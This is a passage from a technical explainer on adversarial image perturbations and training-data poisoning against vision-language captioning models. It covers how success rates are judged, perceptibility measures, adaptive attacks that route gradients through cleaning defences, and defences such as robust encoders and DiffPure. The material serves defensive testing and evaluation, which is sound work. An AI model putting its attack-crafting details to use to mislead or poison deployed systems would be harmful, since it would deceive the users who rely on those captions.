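| A language model rates its similarity to the target at 0.5 or more | Failure |
| Its CLIP similarity to the clean photograph falls sharply | Probably failure, because it still describes a kitchen |
| Its CIDEr score falls sharply | Probably failure, because human captions would also mention a kitchen |

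Researchers use both thresholds. Zhao and colleagues used 0.3 to test M-Attack-V2, and *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) also used 0.3. *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), which introduces the SAGA attack, used 0.5. The judge's instructions can also be lenient, as in *Beyond Random Starts* (2026), where the judge must focus on the main subject and ignore minor differences in detail.

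Keyword matching can be loose too. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* uses GPT-4o to judge whether a description mentions or implies each keyword, so "a puppy in the sand" might count for both "dog" and "beach". The number of keywords required affects the success rate even more. Zhao and colleagues' 97% success rate on Claude Sonnet 5.5 is close to the result under the loosest keyword standard, where 99% of answers matched at least a quarter of the target's keywords. 88% matched at least half, and fewer than half matched them all.

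Embedding similarity is hard to convert into a success rate. When Zhang and colleagues tested the Grounding-Driven Attack on LLaVA, a judge counted 55.4% of the captions as successful attacks, but the average CLIP similarity between caption and clean photograph fell only from 0.315 to 0.297. In the SAGA tests, the distance an attack moved an image's CLIP embedding had a correlation of 0.118 with the judged result on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so it explained only about 1% of the variation in the results.

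An attack can also change many answers without producing what the attacker wanted. In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) used a perturbation budget of 16/255 to try to make four open models include phrases such as "visit www.example.com" in their answers. A text comparison found that 66.4% of 6,615 answers had changed, and a language-model judge rated 46.6% as substantially changed. Only 50 answers (0.76%) contained anything related to the attacker's phrase, and two contained the phrase itself. The attack passed the target phrase through a noise generator that probably lost most of the wording, so these results don't show that exact text is always hard to force.

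The denominator of the success rate also needs checking. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) divides successes by the number of valid, non-empty replies. If a model gave no valid reply to 40 of 100 images and the attack succeeded on 30 of the other 60, the success rate would be 50% by that rule but 30% if every image counted. For classification and question answering, Zhang and colleagues count only images that the model got right before the attack.

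### Checking the judge against people

There is good evidence that language models can judge whether an attack succeeded when the question is simple. Xu and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo to judge whether Shadowcast's persuasion attacks had worked, and its answers matched human judgments 99% of the time on 270 responses per task.

For DPOison-VL, Jian and Yang compared a language-model judge, a text search for the attacker's answer, and their own reading of the responses. The success rates for calling Trump Biden were 79.8%, 79.5% and 79.5%, in that order. For calling a red car blue they were 66.5%, 66.0% and 67.0%, and for calling a red light green 98.0%, 97.0% and 95.5%. Ratings from people who didn't know which result the researchers hoped for would have been a stronger check.

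Similar totals also don't guarantee agreement on individual responses. Two raters who each count 160 successes out of 200 could still disagree on 80 of them. And a high rate of agreement can be partly luck if nearly all the responses get the same verdict. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. If two raters each call 90% of responses successful, they would agree 82% of the time by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). An observed agreement of 91% then gives a kappa of only 0.5.

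Liu and Lao report a kappa of 0.77, which is substantial agreement, between the judge and a "human labeller" on whether an answer contained the attacker's content. The labeller was actually Claude Opus 4.7. Two language models may make the same mistakes, so the figure doesn't show how well the judge agrees with people.

Changing the judge can change the success rate without changing which attack ranks first. When two other language models rescored the captions from the SAGA tests, the rates differed between judges, but SAGA still came first on all five target models. Rankings within one paper are therefore more trustworthy than comparisons of percentages across papers that used different judges.

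### What happened without an attack

In Xu and colleagues' video-game test, the clean model already gave the attacker's answer for about half of the images. If a poisoned model did so for 90%, the attack would have added only about 40 percentage points.

A test-time attack needs at least two controls. Running the model on the unaltered images shows how often it gives the attacker's intended answer without an attack. Running it on images with random noise, under the same size limit as the attack, shows whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect. The judge should score all these answers without knowing which images carry the attack, because it will sometimes count an ordinary difference in wording as a success.

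Zhang and colleagues' results show why this check on the judge is necessary. The weakest attack in their comparison had a judged success rate of 17.6% on LLaVA, even though its captions had a slightly higher average CLIP similarity to the clean photographs than captions produced without an attack. Their results table has no judged success rate for clean images. Some of the 17.6%, and some of the 55.4% for their own attack, could be judging errors or harmless changes in wording.

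The test in *On Success and Simplicity* needs a different control. It gives a model the altered image with an altered text and counts the attack as successful if the model classifies them as mismatched. But if the attack has changed "dog" to "cat" in the text, a model that correctly recognizes the dog should also classify them as mismatched. Pairing the altered text with the clean image would show how many of the successes come from the text alone.

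For poisoning, the control has to be another trained model. Jian and Yang trained some control models on clean data alone and others on clean data plus randomly perturbed pairs, and these models almost never misidentified Trump as Biden.

They also trained some models on the same added pairs but with unaltered images, to separate the effect of the perturbation from that of extra training. InternVL3.5-8B correctly identified 20.0% of green lights before training, 64.5% after training with the unaltered images and 67.5% after training with the poisoned ones. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from ordinary training, which a comparison with the original model alone would not have shown.

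### How many images, and how different they were

A success rate on a small set of images is only an estimate. For a rate $p$ measured on $n$ independently chosen images, the usual 95% margin of error is approximately

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

DPOison-VL's 79.8% success rate on 200 photographs has a margin of error of 5.6 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 74% to 85%. With 1,000 photographs, the margin would be 2.5 points. The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. If an attack fails on all 200 images, its true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

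The difference between two attacks' success rates is less certain than either rate alone. On the Trump-to-Biden task, for example, DPOison-VL succeeded on about 11 more of the 200 photographs when it used the highest-scoring poisons instead of random ones. Since both versions were tested on the same photographs, the useful figures are how many succeeded only with the chosen poisons and how many only with the random ones. Chance would be an unlikely explanation if those counts were 15 and 4, but quite a plausible one if they were 40 and 29. The other two tasks showed similar gains, which makes this one more convincing.

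Some published leads are much smaller than this. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, SAGA scored 26.33% on Llama 4 and the next-best attack scored 25.63%. These percentages fit a test set of 999 images, so the lead is only seven images.

The margin of error accounts only for the choice of photographs. Other sources of variation may explain why Zhao and colleagues' results for GPT-6 Luna differed so much between experiments. The attack crops images at random, the model's answers can vary between runs, and a company can update its model between experiments. Repeating the whole attack several times would show how much the result varies.

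A large number of answers can also come from only a few images. Liu and Lao's 6,615 answers came from seven photographs and screenshots, combined with different questions, phrases and models. The share of answers containing anything related to the attacker's phrase ranged from 0% for a chat screenshot to 1.4% for a scanned bill. Testing more questions on the same seven images would reveal little about the results on other images.

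### Whether people could see the change

Papers often support a claim of invisibility with one of three measures. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, depends only on the typical size of the pixel changes:

$$\text{PSNR}=20\log_{10}\frac{255}{\text{RMSE}}$$

RMSE is the square root of the average squared change in pixel values, in levels on the 0 to 255 scale. A higher PSNR means a smaller change. Changing every value by 8 levels gives a PSNR of 30.1 decibels, and so does changing a quarter of the values by 16 levels and leaving the rest alone. Faint noise across a photograph can therefore have the same PSNR as stronger noise concentrated on a face.

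SSIM, the structural similarity index, equals 1 for identical images. LPIPS compares the features that a trained neural network extracts from two images. It is 0 for identical images and higher for less similar ones. Researchers designed it to follow human judgments more closely than pixel differences do, but it is still a model's estimate of what people would notice.

The measures can disagree, as Jian and Yang's poisoned images show:

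| Photographs | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden | 34.4 dB | 0.870 | 0.147 |
| Green lights | 34.4 dB | 0.881 | 0.185 |
| Blue cars | 34.3 dB | 0.897 | 0.244 |

The PSNR figures are almost identical, with a typical change of about 5 levels. By SSIM, the cars changed least and the photographs of Biden changed most, but LPIPS reverses that order. A paper could therefore make either set look better hidden by reporting only SSIM or only LPIPS.

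Testing whether people notice a perturbation requires human participants. Zhao and colleagues ran two such studies, one of which is easy to misread. In that study, they showed ten participants 40 images, ten from each of four attacks, all at 16/255. They said that half the images were perturbed and asked participants to pick the 20 most suspicious. The participants picked 32% of M-Attack-V2's images, 30% of M-Attack's, 54% of SSA-CWA's and 84% of AnyAttack's.

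Every image was perturbed and everyone had to pick half, so these percentages rank the attacks but are not detection rates. The study also has no false-alarm rate, since measuring one would require unaltered images.

In the other study, participants saw 25 images altered by M-Attack-V2 and 25 unaltered ones, and labelled each as perturbed or clean. The results are averages over ten groups of participants.

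| Budget | Altered images called perturbed | Unaltered images called perturbed |
|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 42% | 2% |
| 8/255 | 27.4% | 6.9% |

At 16/255, people missed more than half of the altered images, but they were nearly always right when they called an image perturbed. "Imperceptible" is therefore too strong, even at 8/255. Participants were looking for perturbations, which ordinary users wouldn't be, but they would probably have found the changes easier to spot if they could have compared each image with the original.

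These results cast doubt on Liu and Lao's description of one of their altered screenshots as perceptually indistinguishable from the original. Their images have a PSNR of about 25.2 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of 14 levels. They also made the noise with AnyAttack's generator, and people picked AnyAttack's images most often.

### Whether the perturbation reached the model

Saving an image can round away very small changes, and a website may then compress or resize the file. Liu and Lao added small random noise during optimisation so that their attack would survive rounding. A reader should check whether the researchers tested the saved file or the version still in memory.

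Resizing can weaken a perturbation without removing it. If neighbouring pixels change by unrelated amounts, averaging each 2 × 2 block shrinks a typical change of 14 levels to about 7, which could still mislead a model.

This makes one of Liu and Lao's results suspicious. They recorded no change in any of BLIP-2's 2,205 answers. They suggest that this may be partly because the images were shrunk from 448 to 224 pixels a side, and that BLIP-2's connecting network, which compresses each image into 32 tokens, may filter out the perturbation. But Zhang and colleagues misled the same version of BLIP-2 on 38.6% of captions with an average budget of 8/255. Zero changes at 16/255 could mean that the software gave BLIP-2 the clean image twice, or that BLIP-2 gave the same answer regardless of the image.

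A tester can check for this by submitting a completely different photograph through the same software. If the answer still doesn't change, the fault is in the test. If it does change, the next step is to measure how much of the perturbation remains at each stage:

1. Save the clean and altered images in the same format, reload them and compare their pixels.
2. Resize both to the model's input size and compare them again.
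3. If the attack is meant to work on a website, upload both, download the website's copies and repeat the comparison.
4. Run the downloaded copies through the open model used to compute the perturbation.

If the attack no longer works on that open model, the website's processing probably disabled it. If it still works on the open model but fails on a commercial one, the perturbation survived the upload but didn't transfer to the commercial model. Zhao and colleagues sent their images directly to the companies' APIs, so their success rates don't measure how well the attack works on photographs that were first uploaded to a social network.

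## Protecting a captioning model with robust encoders and image cleaning

A developer can protect a captioning model from perturbed photographs by giving it a more robust image encoder, or by cleaning each photograph before it reaches the encoder. Changing the encoder requires access to the model's weights. Cleaning works with any captioning model, including one behind a commercial interface, but it can remove real detail along with the perturbation.

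### FARE, a drop-in replacement for CLIP

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, introduced FARE, which fine-tunes CLIP's encoder so that a perturbed photograph gets nearly the same embedding as the clean one. The loss for a photograph $x$ is

$$L(x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|\phi_0(x)-\phi(x+\delta)\big\|_2^2$$

Here $\phi$ is the encoder in training and $\phi_0$ is a frozen copy of the original encoder. PGD searches for the perturbation $\delta$ that moves the embedding furthest from the original embedding, and training updates $\phi$ to reduce that distance.

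Suppose the original encoder maps a clean kitchen photograph to (3, 4), and the worst perturbation moves it to (−1, 7). The loss is 4² + 3² = 25. If, after training, the worst perturbation moves it only to (2.6, 4.3), the loss falls to 0.25. The language model then receives almost the same information with or without the attack.

FARE needs no captions or labels. Schlarmann and colleagues ran it for two passes over ImageNet, about 1.3 million photographs, with ten PGD steps per image. This took about 0.2% of the computing used to train CLIP. Embeddings of unperturbed images stay close to their old values, so a developer can put the new encoder into LLaVA without retraining the rest of the model.

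An earlier method, TeCoA, trained the encoder to match perturbed images with the names of their ImageNet categories, which can distort the embeddings of anything outside those categories. TeCoA also compares embeddings by cosine similarity, which ignores their length, so training can change the lengths, and these affect LLaVA's language model. With both encoders trained at 4/255, LLaVA's CIDEr score on clean COCO photographs was 102.4 with FARE and 88.3 with TeCoA, compared with 115.5 for ordinary CLIP. Under an untargeted attack at 4/255, the scores were 40.9 with FARE, 35.3 with TeCoA and 3.1 with ordinary CLIP.

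Training against smaller perturbations preserves more performance on clean images but gives less protection. FARE trained at 2/255 scored 109.9 on clean photographs and 31.0 under the same attack.

Targeted attacks at 4/255 made LLaVA write the attacker's exact text in all 150 attempts with the ordinary CLIP encoder. They succeeded in three of 150 attempts with FARE trained at 2/255 and in none with FARE trained at 4/255. Zero successes in 150 attempts is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2%.

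### Encoders that don't have to imitate CLIP

Malik and colleagues argue that keeping an encoder close to CLIP's original embeddings limits how robust it can become. They trained LLaVA to work with public encoders that other researchers had trained on perturbed images.

That training takes a lot of compute, so the researchers first ran a quicker check on the candidate encoders. For each one, they trained a single linear layer to map its output to CLIP's, then tested how well the result classified images under PGD at 1/255. Encoders trained on perturbed web images with captions did well, and much better than those trained only on ImageNet. The same difference appeared in captioning.

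LLaVA's training has two stages. The first trains the connecting network to pass visual information to the language model, and the second trains the model to follow instructions. The study's "Align" model goes through both stages as usual, but with a robust encoder, AdvXLCLIP-L. "Align+AT" adds adversarial training in the second stage, with the encoder still frozen. Before each update, three PGD steps at 4/255 alter the image to make the correct answer less likely.

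The table gives CIDEr scores on COCO. The last column uses the stronger of the study's two untargeted attacks.

| Encoder in LLaVA | Training on perturbed images | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 8/255, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | None | 121.3 | 12.9 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| FARE | ImageNet, staying close to CLIP | 108.7 | 67.2 | 48.6 | 17.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet labels | 77.3 | 53.5 | 29.3 | 11.3 |
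| AdvXL-G | Captioned web images, then ImageNet labels | 108.4 | 95.5 | 72.2 | 45.3 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L (Align) | Captioned web images | 120.3 | 102.3 | 81.0 | 53.1 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L (Align+AT) | Captioned web images, then LLaVA's second stage | 112.8 | 102.5 | 84.1 | 56.2 |

Most of the improvement comes from the encoder. Under the stronger attack, replacing FARE with AdvXLCLIP-L raised the score by 35 points, and adversarially training the rest of the model added only three more. The extra training helped more with questions about images, raising average accuracy from 25.9% to 30.2%. The best score in the last column is still less than half of LLaVA's score on clean photographs.

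Adversarial training didn't work with ordinary CLIP. The average captioning score on clean images from COCO and Flickr30k fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and the stronger attack still reduced the score to about zero. Updating the robust encoder during the second stage lowered the average score under the stronger attack from 43.5 to 35.1. A developer who tries this method should therefore start with a robust encoder and keep it frozen.

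Malik and colleagues conclude that training on images with captions matters more than scale alone. Their results are consistent with this but don't separate the effect of captions from that of scale, because none of the encoders was trained on a web-sized set of perturbed images without captions. The ImageNet-only encoder in the table is also smaller.

The encoders differed more under the targeted attacks described earlier. FARE mostly failed at 8/255, while Align and Align+AT suppressed the attacks and kept good captions. FARE had been trained at 4/255, so its failure at 8/255 isn't surprising. It's harder to explain why FARE resisted only partly at 4/255, when Schlarmann and colleagues had recorded no successful attacks in 150 attempts. Malik and colleagues retrained FARE for images of 336 × 336 pixels instead of 224 × 224, which gives an attacker 2.25 times as many values to change. They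 also used some different target sentences, including the short "Please Reset Your Password".

### What a robust encoder costs

AdvXLCLIP-L had little effect on captions for clean images, with an average score of 96.1 compared with 100.3 for CLIP. The paper reports that adversarial training lowered the average from 96.1 to 92.1. But the separate scores it gives after adversarial training, 112.8 for COCO and 64.8 for Flickr30k, average 88.8, so the actual drop may be about seven points instead of four.

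Other losses could matter more to a deployed captioner. Accuracy on questions about text in photographs fell from 42.9% with CLIP to 39.0% with Align, 36.3% with Align+AT and 31.0% with FARE. Between the mildest and most severe simulated fog, the COCO score fell by 14% with CLIP, but by 61% with AdvXLCLIP-L and 84% with FARE. Loss of contrast caused falls of 31%, 95% and 94%, respectively. The paper describes its encoders as more resistant to such corruption than earlier robust ones, which is often true, but an operator captioning images from outdoor cameras might be better off with ordinary CLIP and some form of cleaning.

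The AdvXLCLIP weights are public, so the developer can skip the training that takes the most compute, but still has to run both of LLaVA's training stages. Three PGD steps add three forward and backward passes to each update, so the second stage takes roughly four times as much compute as it would without them.

A robust encoder also loses most of its benefit if the model uses an ordinary encoder alongside it. In separate experiments, LLaVA with AdvXL-G scored 93.2 on COCO at 4/255. When the researchers added CLIP as a second encoder, the score fell to 18.1 because the attacker could mislead the model through CLIP.

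Even FARE works very well against an attacker who doesn't know that the encoder has been replaced. Perturbations computed at 8/255 on a model with ordinary CLIP reduced that model's COCO score to 2.0, but a model with FARE still scored 114.1 against them. Perturbations computed on the FARE model itself reduced its score to 19.1. FARE's weights are public, so an attacker who guesses that the model uses FARE can download the encoder and use it to compute perturbations.

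### Why cleaning an image can break a perturbation

Cleaning relies on the perturbation being more fragile than the photograph's content. Each method exploits this differently:

- **Fewer colour levels.** Reducing each colour value to 4 bits leaves 16 levels, spaced 17 apart. A red value of 120 becomes 119, and so does a perturbed value of 112, so the change disappears. But a perturbed value of 128 becomes 136, which doubles the change. On average, rounding leaves much of the perturbation in place.
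- **JPEG compression.** JPEG divides the image into 8 × 8 blocks, describes each as a mix of coarse and fine patterns, and stores the fine patterns less precisely. Pixel-level noise suffers most, while broad changes in brightness or colour can survive.
- **Added noise.** A perturbation depends on many small changes working together. Random noise can move the image away from the narrow region where they have their full effect.
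- **Regeneration.** DiffPure adds much stronger noise, then uses a diffusion model to reconstruct a plausible photograph.

DiffPure's first step mixes the perturbed image with noise $\eta$:

$$x_t=\sqrt{a}\,(x+\delta)+\sqrt{1-a}\;\eta$$

With $a=0.9$ and pixel values from −1 to 1, the noise has a typical strength of about 40 levels on the 0 to 255 scale, five times an 8-level perturbation. The diffusion model was trained on ordinary photographs, so it is unlikely to recreate the perturbation. It may also fail to recreate small details such as a sign or a distant bird. Adding less noise would preserve more of the photograph, but also more of the perturbation.

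*Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (2025) compares its own diffusion method with DiffPure, a trainable form of JPEG, and CLIPure, which cleans the CLIP embedding instead of the pixels. It also tests robust encoders on the same tasks, so developers can use the results to choose between robust encoders and cleaning.

### What survived cleaning

Wang and colleagues tested four cleaning methods against SGHA-Attack, using 8/255 perturbations computed on surrogate encoders. One of them, ComDefend, uses a neural network to compress and rebuild the image. The table shows how often the attacker's target description still appeared.

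| Model | No cleaning | 4-bit colour | JPEG, quality 75 | ComDefend | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser | 89.4% | 81.7% | 77.1% | 56.0% | 27.2% |
| BLIP-2 | 94.7% | 73.9% | 27.4% | 24.3% | 18.5% |
| LLaVA | 96.4% | 76.4% | 38.1% | 18.0% | 11.9% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 73.4% | 44.4% | 15.8% | 7.4% | 3.8% |

DiffPure gave the best protection on all four models, and reducing the colours gave the least. JPEG compression stopped most targeted attacks on BLIP-2 but few on UniDiffuser, so results for one captioner don't reliably predict results for another.

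Stopping the target description doesn't guarantee a correct caption. After DiffPure, the judge still counted 37.4% of LLaVA's answers as successful untargeted attacks, and 70.1% of UniDiffuser's. DiffPure itself may have caused some of these errors, but the comparison has no results for unperturbed photographs put through DiffPure, which would show how many.

### Adding noise or changing the prompt

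Malik and colleagues tested added noise as a defense for LLaVA with ordinary CLIP. Under the stronger attack, the noise raised captioning and question-answering scores from near zero to about the level of the robust models, with little loss on clean images.

Adding noise could work because it brings a perturbed image's features closer to those of the clean image. Their average cosine similarity was 0.53 without noise and rose to 0.71 as the researchers added noise. With Align+AT, it was already about 0.95 and hardly changed, so noise gave the robust models only small additional gains.

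Rewording the prompt helped much less. The researchers tried warning LLaVA that the image might be perturbed, stating that it was, and starting the prompt with random characters or an irrelevant sentence. An earlier study had found that such changes helped against a simpler attack. Against the stronger attack, they helped only marginally with ordinary CLIP and somewhat more with the robust models.

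### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

An adaptive attack includes the defence in the calculation of the perturbation. For an untargeted attack on a captioner with a cleaning step, the attacker solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{r}\Big[L\big(\theta;\,C_r(x+\delta),\,q,\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $C_r$ is the cleaning method, $r$ stands for any random choices it makes, and $L$ is the loss of the true caption $y$. If the defence adds noise, the attacker averages the gradient over many noisy copies. If it rounds values, as JPEG does, the true gradient is zero almost everywhere, so the attacker uses a smooth approximation. Attacking DiffPure this way is harder and takes more computation because the gradient has to pass through many generation steps, but that doesn't guarantee the defence will hold.

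Testing a defence only with perturbations made before it was applied shows whether it disrupts attacks that weren't designed to survive it. JPEG compression stopped every basic attack in the study of mislabelled training images, but 89% of the attacks adapted to compression succeeded. Wang and colleagues call their cleaning tests "defense-aware", but they don't describe recomputing SGHA-Attack's perturbations for each defence. The low success rates after DiffPure are therefore best read as results against an attacker who didn't expect DiffPure.

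The noise results are more trustworthy because Malik and colleagues averaged the attack over noisy copies of each image, with noise drawn from a range that covered the defender's. They caution, however, that noise doesn't protect against a fully adaptive attacker with complete access, and recommend it only as a practical black-box defence. A tester should keep increasing the number of noisy copies and attack steps until the captioning score stops falling.

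Robust encoders need the same scrutiny. FARE's score at 8/255 was 48.6 under the simpler attack and 17.9 under the stronger one, so a paper that used only the simpler attack would have reported more than twice the score. Schlarmann and colleagues likewise found that targeted attacks were much less successful with 500 steps than with 10,000. If a perturbation computed on a surrogate model does more damage than one computed directly on the defended system, there is probably a problem with the direct attack's gradients or settings, because the direct attack has more information and should do at least as well.

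### An order of work for a deployed captioner

1. **Decide which errors matter.** A service that describes holiday photographs can tolerate more than one that screens images for moderators. Choose a perturbation budget, and collect several hundred photographs of the kind the service handles, including dark, foggy and text-heavy ones.
2. **Measure the undefended system.** Record captions for clean images, for images with random noise, and for targeted and untargeted attacks. If the weights are unavailable, use transfer attacks from several surrogates.
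3. **Replace the encoder if possible.** For a captioner built on a frozen CLIP encoder, FARE is the cheapest first trial because the rest of the model can stay as it is. If attacks at 8/255 matter and the budget allows retraining, try AdvXLCLIP-L. Add adversarial training only if its gain on the service's own images justifies the cost, and remove any ordinary encoder that works alongside the robust one.
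4. **Test cheap cleaning.** Try JPEG compression and added noise on the copy sent to the captioner, and keep the original file. Run clean photographs through the same process to find out how much the captions suffer.
5. **Reserve DiffPure for a small share of images.** At around 45 seconds per large image in the mislabelling study, it is too slow for most live services. It may suit images that a moderator has flagged, or those whose captions change sharply after light compression. An adaptive attacker can try to avoid that check too.
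6. **Attack the complete system.** Compute new perturbations through the resizing, cleaning and encoder together, with enough steps and random draws for the results to settle. Compare the defences at the same budget, and include their errors on clean images.
7. **Repeat the test after each change.** A new encoder, image size or compression setting can change which perturbations work. Keep the old attack images as a quick check for faults, but compute new ones before deciding that an update is safe.
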